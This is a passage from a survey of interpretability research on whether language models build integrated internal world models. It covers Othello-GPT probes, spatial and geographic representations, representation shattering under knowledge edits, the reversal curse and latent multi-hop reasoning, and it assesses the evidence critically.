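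Nanda and colleagues got the same result by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which gave 0.10 errors compared with 2.72. Making an occupied square empty gave only 0.02.

Whether a move is legal depends on whole lines of squares, so changing one disc should permit some moves elsewhere on the board and forbid others. The model's predictions changed accordingly after these edits. Its computations must therefore reflect which squares line up with each other, at least well enough to find the legal moves.

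Li and colleagues also measured how much each square contributed to a prediction. In the model trained on random games, nearly all the influence came from the squares that made the move legal. A second model, trained on about 112,000 human championship games, also drew on squares far from the move. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the second model treats the squares as a connected system. Their reading is reasonable because expert players choose moves by looking at the whole board, although this model made many more illegal predictions (5.17%) than the first.

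The result extends to other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the training with seven kinds of language model, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence for an internal board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer model.

### Left, right, above and behind

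Ordinary language models also encode some spatial relations linearly. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly.

The researchers tested whether these relations were arranged like directions in space. They checked whether opposites pointed in opposite directions and whether relations could be added, so that the direction for "above" plus the direction for "right" would equal the one for "diagonally above and to the right". For the four diagonals, the sum and the measured direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are at right angles.

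That figure holds only for activations compressed to a few principal components. In the full activations, the similarity was 0.40, an angle of about 67 degrees. Likewise, "in front" and "behind" at layer 24 were almost perfect opposites in the compressed space but nearly at right angles in the full one. So a small part of the activation has a clear spatial layout that much of the rest does not follow. Even that layout may partly reflect wording, because a sentence about a diagonal presumably includes the words for both directions.

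Tehenan and colleagues then added one of the directions to the last token's activation and asked the model where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in 74% of 600 cases. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". The researchers suspect that multi-word phrases are harder to steer, but this does not explain the low rate for "behind", a single word.

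This is much weaker evidence of use than the Othello edits. The researchers changed the activation just before the model answered and counted a success if the right word appeared, so the change might only have made the word "left" more likely. A better test would move the cup and then ask about something that follows from its new position, such as which of two other objects it is now closer to.

### Editing one fact and distorting the rest

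If a model stored every fact separately, changing one should not affect the others. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, tested this on facts that form a shared structure. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in a ring in three different random orders. Each fact linked an entity to another that was one, two, three or four steps away in either direction on one of the rings, which gave eight relations per ring and 24 in total. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts.

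The facts in such a ring depend on one another. If B is one step clockwise from A, then A is one step anticlockwise from B, and C, the next entity after B, is two steps from A. The researchers withheld direct statements of some of these facts to see whether the model could infer them. They found that the trained model's activations reproduced the ring.

Nishi and colleagues then edited single facts with a standard method that alters a model's weights. Each edit changed the intended fact, but it also displaced the activations of other entities and sometimes destroyed the ring. They call this *representation shattering*. The model got worse at recalling unedited facts and at drawing inferences from them. Edits that moved an entity further around the ring caused more distortion, and they report that the degree of distortion predicted how much accuracy fell. They observed similar shattering in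 Llama and Mamba models when they edited facts about the days of the week. Preliminary tests with countries and their cities suggest that shattering also affects tree-shaped representations.

This is some of the most direct evidence that facts about different entities are stored together. Damage to the shape formed by the activations came with damage to the model's answers, which is stronger evidence than the shape alone. Alternatively, the facts may merely share weights, so that editing one could harm others even if they were unrelated. The link between the damage and distance around the ring makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, though moving an entity farther may also require a larger change to the weights.

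The same experiment shows that the arrangement is fragile, because facts that were stored together did not change together in an orderly way. Someone who learns that two stations on a circular railway have swapped places can redraw that part of the map and leave the rest intact. The edited models lost parts of the map that the new fact did not concern. As evidence about integrated knowledge, the experiment supports shared organization but counts against the ability to take in a change.

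It would be unfair to blame the models for all of this. Changing one link in a ring contradicts many other facts, so no edit could leave everything else true. In real cases it is often unclear what should follow. Nishi and colleagues ask what a model should conclude if someone edits it to say that Reggie Miller, and not Michael Jordan, was the most valuable basketball player of 1998. Should it also put Miller on Jordan's team? The editing method is also an outside intervention on the weights, and ordinary training might make the same change with less damage. (Whether edited facts reach their consequences in practice is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

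### From matching structure to representation

Many researchers move from "the activations are arranged like the world" to "the model represents the world". Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines what would justify this step. On the view he considers, one structure represents another only if three things hold:

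1. The system performs some task.
2. It does so by means of an internal part whose relations match those among the things the task concerns.
3. Its success depends on how good the match is.

His main example is the rat's hippocampus, where certain cells are active when the rat is in certain places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and in several models of route planning, the brain uses these links to find a short path. If the links matched the wrong layout, the rat would take the wrong route.

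The match in the second condition is not enough by itself, because matches are easy to find. This worry goes back at least to the mathematician Max Newman in 1928. Someone could name any seven pebbles after the days of the week and call two pebbles "adjacent" if their days are. The pebbles would then match the week perfectly, but only because of how that person chose to describe them. Distances between activations are a less arbitrary relation, but researchers still choose the layer, the probe and the projection, and they can try different choices until something fits.

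Li and colleagues plotted the directions that their probes had learned for the squares of the Othello board. Neighbouring squares tended to have similar directions, so the plot looked somewhat like the board. However, probes fitted to an untrained network, which contains only random projections of the moves, gave a jumbled version of the same grid. This is probably because neighbouring squares often have related contents, so probes that learn to predict them end up with similar weights. If so, part of the grid comes from the labels the researchers supplied.

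The grid was clearer in the trained network, and Beckmann and Queloz found a still closer match when they repeated the analysis with linear "mine" and "yours" probes. They argue that this counts against the sceptical view that the board is only something an observer could extract from the model, as one could find jet streams in a climate model that has no variable for them. A conventional program could store the squares at arbitrary memory addresses, and nothing forced the network to place neighbouring squares together. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown that the model uses this arrangement, and that the random network's grid is a reason for caution.

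Coincidence is easier to rule out when the match gets closer as models improve. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) finds that larger and better language models represent words in ways that more closely resemble human brain responses, and argues that Newman's objection does not apply to them. Garg's comparison with simple inputs is another check. Counts of short letter sequences in place names predict world coordinates with an R² of 0.61, but Llama-2's probes did considerably better, so the spelling of the names explains only part of its map.

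The main reply to the objection is that a structure counts as a representation only if the model uses it. This requirement distinguishes cases that look alike on a plot. The weekday circle meets it in Mistral and Llama 3, where changing the angle changed the answer, but there is no sign that it does in GPT-2. In Othello-GPT, the encoding of each square's contents meets it, but the grid formed by the probes' directions has not yet passed such a test. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) also points out that separate probes can decode the board but don't capture that squares and colours are distinct concepts, which combine in the same way across the board.

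Williams raises the further possibility that a structure in the model matches the world only because both match the text. For example, the order of the days is also a pattern in how people write about days, and an Othello position follows from the list of moves. A successful intervention shows that the model uses the structure, but not whether the structure is about discs or sequences of words. Williams still considers it a real possibility that models trained only on text represent the world itself. This distinction matters less for the question of integration, because a model could organize and combine its information well whether that information is about the world or the text.

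### What a board game can and cannot show

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, yet it learned to keep track of the hidden state of the board, update it after every move and use it to choose its output. This refutes the claim, held by some critics, that a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can learn nothing but surface correlations. Researchers could check the state exactly because the board is simple and fully known, whereas such exact checks are rarely possible with ordinary text.

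The conditions were also unusually favourable. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the moves determine the state of every square. All 20 million training games used the same board and rules, so tracking the board helped with nearly every prediction. Text about the world is incomplete and often contradictory, and knowing Oslo's exact latitude helps predict very few sentences. Training therefore puts much less pressure on a general-purpose model to build one shared structure for everything.

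The board also differs from most of what people mean by a model's knowledge. Othello-GPT computes the board from the moves of the current game and doesn't keep it after the game ends. A fact such as who owns Beats Music has to be stored in the weights and available in any conversation. Tracking a position is therefore weak evidence that a model combines facts learned from different documents when a question needs both.

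The model did not rely only on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the whole board was readable with the first layer at which all the predicted moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the one where the board became readable, and this became more common towards the end. By then most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has opposing discs around it. The board representation still affected predictions in these late positions, where editing it reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several mechanisms for the same task, or that it makes a quick guess in the early layers and later uses the board to correct it.

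## Whether the model uses the structure

Othello-GPT uses its internal board only to choose legal moves, whereas people use a map for many purposes. For example, someone who learns that Oslo lies farther north than they thought can revise their guesses about its winters, its summer daylight and its distance from Rome.

For a model with an internal map, this suggests three separate claims:

- *Presence:* the information is in the activations. A probe can read Oslo's latitude.
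- *Influence:* the information affects the output. Changing it by hand changes at least one answer.
- *Shared use:* one structure serves many different questions. The same change alters the model's answers about Oslo's winters, daylight and distance from Rome, each in the right way.

Knowledge is integrated only if the model uses the same representation for different kinds of questions. A model could store a place's latitude twice, once for questions about climate and once for questions about distance. Both copies could be correct and influence its answers, but a correction to one might leave the other unchanged. Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway were divided in this way, and each fragment guided what he did.

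### Neurons that follow place and date

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes showed only that information about place and time was present in the model, so the researchers also searched Llama-2 for single neurons that track it. A *neuron* is one unit of an MLP. It computes a number from a weighted sum of the residual stream, and that number scales what the neuron adds back to the stream. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights. Some of these neurons tracked location or date quite well for every kind of entity in the lists. Their weights came from ordinary training on text, without any list of coordinates.

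They then intervened on one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, whose weights gave a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The prompts had the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value on every token, and repeated this with a range of values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried (one song, one film and one book). As a control, they did the same with nine other neurons from the layer.

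Changing the top answer with one neuron out of thousands is a large effect, but the test covered only three famous titles and one question. A neuron that simply made the digit "8" more likely after "19" would produce the same result, and a comparison with nine arbitrary neurons does little to rule that out. Asking whether the song came out before the moon landing, or how old its writer was at the time, would be more informative.

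A second experiment hints that the model uses these neurons more widely. Gurnee and Tegmark set two space neurons and two time neurons each to zero in turn, ran the model on Wikipedia articles and listed the ten passages where its prediction of the next token worsened most. For one space neuron, the passages were about climate, and the model became worse at completing codes such as "Aw", which stands for tropical savanna. In the worst case, the probability it gave the right token fell to about an eighth. For the other space neuron, the word the model had trouble predicting was often "Europe", as in a sentence about Mount Etna. The time neuron from the decade experiment mattered mostly for the titles of albums and songs, and only two of its ten passages were about a year.

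If a neuron that tracks location also helps with climate codes, the model may be using location to answer questions that do not ask for it. But any neuron has ten passages where removing it hurts the model's predictions most, and Gurnee and Tegmark report neither the average effect nor a comparison with other neurons. They "conjecture, but do not show" that such features belong to a broader world model.

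### Moving a city

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on representations of geographic position in GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion), both smaller than Llama-2. They fitted probes for the coordinates of cities in 100 countries, then changed a city's activation in small steps so that the probe's reading moved either towards the city's true position or away from it.

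In the main test, GPT-Neo completed sentences such as "Paris is located in the country of". The researchers changed the layer 12 activation of the place name's last token in 80 steps, then let the model continue.

| Direction of the change | Right country as top answer | Right country in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true position | +0.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Away from the true position | −50 points | −70 points |

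Chen and colleagues suggest that better positions hardly helped because GPT-Neo was already close to the best it could do. But accuracy fell by 50 points to nearly zero, so the model must have initially given the wrong country for about half of the cities. If it worked out countries from positions, correcting the positions should have corrected many of those answers, unless the positions were already right.

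The collapse in the other direction is hard to interpret. Steps towards the truth stop when the probe's prediction is correct, but steps away may have no natural end. With a linear probe and squared error, each step away multiplies the error by a constant factor. If each step increased the error by 10%, 80 steps would multiply it by about 2,000. An activation that far from anything the model normally computes could disrupt its answers to any question, geographic or not. Chen and colleagues do not report the effect of random changes of similar size for this test.

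They did include random noise in another experiment, where they trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The noise had no effect on the classifier's accuracy, which rose steadily as they moved the cities' positions towards their true locations and fell as they moved them away. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

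A model with no map, only an on-off switch for each country, would also behave as if the city had moved. To move the probe's reading west, the intervention would turn the eastern switches down and the western ones up, in proportion to their longitudes. The model would then be less likely to name Asian countries and more likely to name American ones.

Williams raises two further objections. The first is that Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the truth, although these models had learned only to predict text, so success for them means predicting text well. The second is that Chen and colleagues tested only for a match with real-world space, not for a match with patterns in the text, which is his alternative.

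The experiments tested only which country a model names. They make it likely that whatever the probe reads has some influence on that answer, but they do not show that the influence comes from coordinates.

In their patching study, De Sabbata and colleagues replaced the activations for a stated distance with those for "near" and measured how far this moved the whole set of next-word probabilities towards those for "near". The study concerns information in the prompt, not stored geography. Longer distances generally had stronger effects, but "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles" were exceptions, perhaps because people often use these phrases loosely. Given what was measured, a strong effect shows that the model processes the number, but not that it names cities at the right distance. The researchers call the results preliminary.

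### Marcus's objection

These experiments bear on Marcus's objection that correlating with space is different from having a model of space. His main demand is that a model of geography be usable for other purposes, such as navigation, and support reliable answers to new questions. For example, a system with such a model should be able to tell whether Newark lies off the coast of the United States, or whether every route between two kingdoms on an invented map passes through a third. He makes the same point about chess, and doubts that a language model could pause after 37 moves and reliably count the white bishops.

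The objection is now too strong if it claims that such structures are only correlations. Researchers have changed a model's output by editing its representation of a weekday, a musician's instrument or an Othello board. The evidence is weaker for stored geography, but the time neuron and the Tokyo experiment are both evidence that the model makes some use of the map.

The objection still stands as a demand for evidence that the model uses the same representation to answer different questions. None of these studies changed a city's location in the representation and then asked the model several different questions about that city, which is roughly what Ernest Davis proposed when he asked about distances from the misplaced cities. Correct answers alone would not be enough either, because texts state the distances between many large cities and a model could have memorized them.

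Some of the other complaints are less convincing. Davis points out that the published map treats longitude as a straight line whose ends never meet, but Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale when they fitted the probe. People can also know where Newark is without being able to read an invented map, and vice versa.

### What makes an internal state a representation

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what a structure must do to count as a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions. A system's internal state R represents a feature z if:

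1. R carries information about z.
2. The system is able to use that information.
3. Using it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
4. R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Information here means *mutual information*,

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

where H(R) is the average uncertainty about R and H(R | z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known. The first condition requires only that this be above zero, which is easy to satisfy because so many things correlate. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works. It represents the streets and not the ink, because its owner uses it to get around and never to answer questions about ink.

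Yetman also argues that behaviour cannot show whether a system uses a map unless we also examine its internal workings. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home on a familiar route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, yet she arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or taken every right turn in a town where that happens to work. If she had failed, she might still have had a perfect map but been stopped by roadworks.

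Llama-2's representation of geography seems to meet the first two conditions. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so they can read whatever a linear probe can. The evidence for the other two conditions is only partial, and comes from a few neurons and one question about countries. Yetman judges that Othello-GPT's representation of the board meets all four.

Harding (2023) ties representation to a particular task, so a state might represent latitude for naming countries but not for estimating distances. Yetman rejects this because a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city. This seems right as a description of what maps are for, and it comes close to requiring shared use across tasks. But Harding's account fits the available evidence better, since most experiments establish a causal role in one task at a time.

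The other disagreement is over a view Williams considers, that a structure represents something only if the system's success depends on how well the structure matches that thing. Yetman replies that an accurate map is still a map even if the person using it always holds it the wrong way round and so reliably gets lost.

A system could meet all four conditions and still lack integrated knowledge, because it can have several representations of the same thing. Such duplicates are hard to detect. If two mechanisms do the same job, disabling one may change nothing, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it had no role.

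### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training tends to produce duplicate representations of the same idea. They call a representation *fractured* if the network uses separate pieces to handle one idea, such as addition, in different contexts. It is *entangled* if changing one thing also changes unrelated things. A *unified factored* representation stores each idea once and keeps it separate from the others.

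Their main example is a pair of networks that draw the same skull. One evolved on Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred images, and the other learned to copy the result. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a single picture shows everything the network can do. Sheppard and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they recreated the butterfly.

As with the butterfly, only the evolved Picbreeder network follows the symmetry internally, while the copy seems to draw the two halves separately. The researchers also varied individual weights. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways unrelated to the parts of a face. Random changes across many weights produced the same difference between the networks.

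The difference affects how a network takes in new information, because it learns by changing its weights. A network that stores the symmetry once can adjust both halves together, while one that stores the halves separately has to learn the same change twice.

A language model may be more likely to store an idea only once than the network trained to copy the skull, because that network learned from one picture, while a language model is trained on addition in many contexts and has limited space. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on very many skulls might learn their symmetry. They also think the order of learning matters. The Picbreeder skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, while a language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time.

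Their behavioural evidence from language models is thin, and the models are now old. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but was wrong every time about three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. That comparison is not quite fair, because replacing words can conflict with keeping a sentence grammatical.

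Kumar and colleagues reply that a model that stops making an error has not necessarily become unified, because the copied skull is also flawless. This is true, but it means that no amount of correct behaviour could count against their hypothesis, and only evidence from inside a model can decide it.

One analysis of Othello-GPT found that it works out the state of the board using many narrow rules. For example, one rule applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. Later layers then use the resulting board state to choose moves. This suggests that a model can form a unified, usable representation even when it computes that representation in a fragmented way.

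### Navigating with and without a map

Training data can determine whether a model builds a map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three models with the GPT-2 small architecture on 4-by-4 grids. The squares in each grid had new, arbitrary names, so a model had to work out the layout from a written walk such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef".

| Training | Accuracy on its own task | Accuracy on 5 by 5 grids |
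|---|---|---|
| Predicting the steps of random walks | above 96% after 30 steps | 98.3% of next steps |
| Finding shortest paths, after a walk that visits every square once | 100% | 3.6% of paths from one edge to the opposite edge |
| The same, followed by practice with partial random walks | above 97% | 42.2% of paths |

The next-step and full-path scores on larger grids are not directly comparable, because several next steps are usually acceptable, while the whole path has to be correct.

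An intervention by Baumgartner and colleagues provides better evidence. They erased the activations of all the past direction words at the input to a given layer. If a model has already turned the walk into a map by that layer, the erasure should not affect its accuracy. When the random-walk model had to complete loops of four to twelve steps, erasing the directions in early layers brought its accuracy close to zero, but erasing them from layer 8 onwards made no difference. A linear probe could also read each square's coordinates at layer 8, with an R² of about 0.93. The two path-finding models depended on the direction words through all twelve layers. Training on random walks helped the third model with unfamiliar grids, but did not change this dependence.

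The random-walk model comes closer to shared use than any of the geographic examples. It could continue a walk, close a loop, and return to the start after visiting every square. But when the walk was short, it relied on a shortcut for reversing its last step. Its accuracy was 100% after two or three steps, dropped to 71% after about eleven, and recovered once the walk was long enough to reveal the grid.

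The experiment shows that training to predict the next token can produce either a map or a method that works without one. It cannot show which of these training on ordinary text produces in large language models. The model builds its map from the prompt, as Othello-GPT does, and does not store it for later conversations.

### Three kinds of spatial question

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, looked for shared use in ordinary language models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. They wrote three kinds of problem in English, Chinese and Arabic. The first describes how objects lie relative to each other and asks about two that the text does not directly compare. The second asks which way someone faces after a series of turns. The third gives a starting point and a list of movements, and asks for the final position. The models had to answer with a single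 token, without written reasoning.

In English, the instruction-tuned Qwen model solved 49% of the problems about relative position, 28% of those about turns and 62% of those about movements. Llama scored 4% or lower, which is worse than guessing, so it may have failed to answer in the required form. Probes could partly decode relative positions and final coordinates from the middle layers of both models (R² of about 0.4), but not the direction someone was facing.

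These representations had some influence on the model's answers. When An and colleagues replaced middle-layer activations with those for a different position, the answers shifted towards that position. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 14.5% on the movement problems. They report a 29% drop on the turn problems, but that figure is hard to interpret because the model was already close to guessing on them.

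They found little sign that the models used the same spatial features across different kinds of problem. They used sparse autoencoders to identify spatial features for each kind, and only 12 to 18% of these features overlapped between kinds. The features that mattered most also differed between languages, even where accuracy was similar. This is the sort of internal evidence that would support the fracture hypothesis. Part of the result may come from the method, because the researchers trained the autoencoders on whichever layers suited each kind of problem. Models of this size that cannot write out their reasoning are also a poor guide to what current systems can do.

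### Good estimates and poor moves

A model may also have accurate information when it needs it and still choose badly. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied this in games with hidden information, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between A and B. The opponent picks each option with a fixed probability that the model does not know. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves, then replies with one letter.

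Suppose A earns 8 points if the opponent also plays A and 1 point otherwise, while B earns 4 points if the opponent plays A and 6 otherwise. Against an opponent who plays A 70% of the time, A earns 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 points on average, and B earns 4.6. A player with a good estimate of how often the opponent plays A only needs to compare these two averages.

A linear probe could decode such an estimate from the models' activations, and the decoded estimate was usually more accurate than the one the models gave when asked. The best reply to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama scored about 34, but it would have scored about 97 if it had played the best reply to its decoded estimate.

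Sobotka and colleagues also steered the models' activations towards a different opponent. In the simple game, this moved play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. In a version of poker, steering gpt-oss did no better than chance. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but did not consistently improve them. The models were also strongly biased towards the letter A, whichever action it stood for.

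Failure to use the estimate explains only part of the gap between estimates and moves. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one option is better whatever the opponent does. A player can get those games right without any estimate, and a model that gets them wrong has failed at something simpler than using an estimate. The estimate is also close to a count of the opponent's past moves, and a probe fitted directly to the game's history did almost as well. The models may therefore have held little more than a record of the game, which the probe turned into an estimate.

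On Yetman's account, a model that makes poor moves from accurate information could still represent its opponent, like the driver holding the map the wrong way round. The failure matters more for integration, because knowledge that doesn't reach the decision isn't available for making it. The weakness may partly reflect older models that answer without reasoning. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between information and moves largely closed in games with two options but reopened with three.

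## When models connect stored facts and when they do not

A model with integrated knowledge should be able to combine two stored facts even if no text in its training data put them together. Researchers test this by asking questions, and the results depend heavily on whether the model can write out intermediate steps before answering. If it must give a *direct answer*, it has to do any combining within its layers. With *written reasoning*, also known as chain of thought, it can look up one fact, write it down, and use that text to look up the next. Direct answers are better evidence of how the stored facts are connected, while written reasoning shows what the model can do with them.

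### Facts that work in only one direction

The best-known failure involves a single fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on invented facts about fictional people. For some people the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others the description came first. Each group had 30 facts in 30 different wordings. The researchers then asked about every fact from both ends, and GPT-3 had to answer directly:

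| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model was given a description, the probability it assigned to the right name was no higher than for a random name from the training data. Larger models, more facts and extra examples of other facts in both orders did not help. But when the prompt itself contains "A is B", a model such as GPT-4 easily infers "B is A".

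Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It was right 79% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When they asked it to name the child of each parent it had named, it was right 33% of the time, even though one success in ten attempts counted. This result is harder to interpret than that of the first test, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming parents than children.

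People also have reversal failures. In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack could not say who lived in 23-H, but he presumably could have if someone had listed a few neighbours.

A model may fail to reverse a fact because it does not grasp that two relations are inverses of each other, or because it has learned only to produce the words in one order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses controlled data to separate these explanations and finds that word order causes the failures. When the training data contained facts in both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical.

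In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact. The models did far better on questions that reversed the order in which a fact was stated. The researchers argue that more ordinary text would not have the same effect, because most facts are rare and even training on the whole internet does not solve the problem.

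### Why a lookup does not run backwards

This is consistent with the finding that models store many attributes in a common linear form, because that lookup goes from a subject to its attributes and doesn't provide a way to get from an attribute back to the subject.

Take the simplest case, in which a fact is one weight linking two features. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first for Tom Cruise and the second for Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The fact that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother is then a table M with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Multiplying M by the activation for Cruise gives

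M × (1, 0) = (0, 1),

which is Pfeiffer. Multiplying it by the activation for Pfeiffer gives

M × (0, 1) = (0, 0),

which is nothing at all. To get from Pfeiffer to Cruise, the table would need a 1 in the opposite corner. That is a separate weight, and a sentence in which the model has to predict "Pfeiffer" after "Cruise" gives training no reason to change it.

Linear relational embeddings work in the same way. Hernandez and colleagues ran one backwards to change which instrument a model associated with a musician, but they did that calculation outside the model, which only computes forwards. When a question names Pfeiffer, the early layers have to add "Tom Cruise" to the activation for her name before any later layer can extract it. Training on sentences about Cruise instead teaches the early layers to add "Pfeiffer" to the activation for his name.

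For many relations, even a perfect inverse would not identify one answer. Thousands of musicians play the guitar, for example. So a high faithfulness score for an LRE is not evidence that the model will answer the reverse question correctly, nor does a reversal failure count against the LRE.

### Reverse questions in newer models

For facts from Wikipedia, the gap between the two directions is now fairly small. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) and, in reverse, which band played its first gig there. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could complete the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse when it answered directly. When it wrote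 out its reasoning, the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2.

Wikipedia facts often appear elsewhere in the reverse order, so these figures are not comparable with the near-zero scores from fine-tuning. The figures still show that the reversal curse is a much smaller practical problem for popular knowledge than it was for GPT-4.

In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. A model can answer such questions using only the forward link. When "Oasis" is among the options, it can start from Oasis, recall the Boardwalk and match that to the question. With written reasoning, it can likewise propose several bands and check each one. Getting the right answer this way is useful to anyone using the model, but it doesn't establish Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that the models have stored the link in both directions and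 merely fail to retrieve it. Whether a reverse link exists remains open.

Recall also depended on whether the models reasoned in writing and on how popular a fact's Wikipedia page was. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but their knowledge was fragmented. Without written reasoning, they failed to reliably recall about 30% of all the facts, where reliable recall meant answering questions in both directions and in different wordings. With written reasoning, they still failed on 11 to 12%. Recall was worst for facts from rarely visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of these facts but directly recalled only 63.3% of the ones it had encoded, compared with 84.6% for popular pages.

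Surprisingly, written reasoning helps here even though there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect on other one-step questions. It occurs partly because the model writes down related facts, which help it retrieve the one it needs. But if the model invents some of those related facts, its final answer is also more likely to be invented.

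### Questions that need two facts

A harder test is a question whose answer depends on two separate facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote a large set of these, chosen so that no text was likely to contain the combination and so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer directly:

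| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

The improvement since GPT-4 is large, and all three models are now old. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so the improvement has not been steady. On questions that need four facts, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini scores are a little uncertain because nobody can switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen.

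The top two models, Gemini and Opus 4, scored higher on two-fact questions when the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. Gemini's score rose from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%, even though the numbers were irrelevant to the questions. The extra tokens presumably let the model do more computation before it answers. Some of the benefit of written reasoning may therefore come from the additional computation, regardless of what the words are.

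When Greenblatt put all the necessary facts into the prompt as tables and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, so chaining itself is not the obstacle. The model has more trouble when it must recall the facts from its weights, and accuracy then depends on which facts it needs. Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52% on a selection of better-known facts.

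Newly taught facts are the hardest to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew, for example when the invented fact linked a fictional person to a real thing.

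#### Where the second lookup has to happen

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to the order of a model's layers. The researchers trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on an artificial world in which 20 facts linked each entity to other entities. The training data included every fact individually, but its two-step questions used only some of the facts.

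The researchers then tested the model on new two-step questions for which it had learned both facts. It learned to answer them when the second step used a fact from the practised part, and its accuracy eventually became perfect when both steps did. When the second step used a fact that had appeared only individually in training, its accuracy stayed near chance however long training went on.

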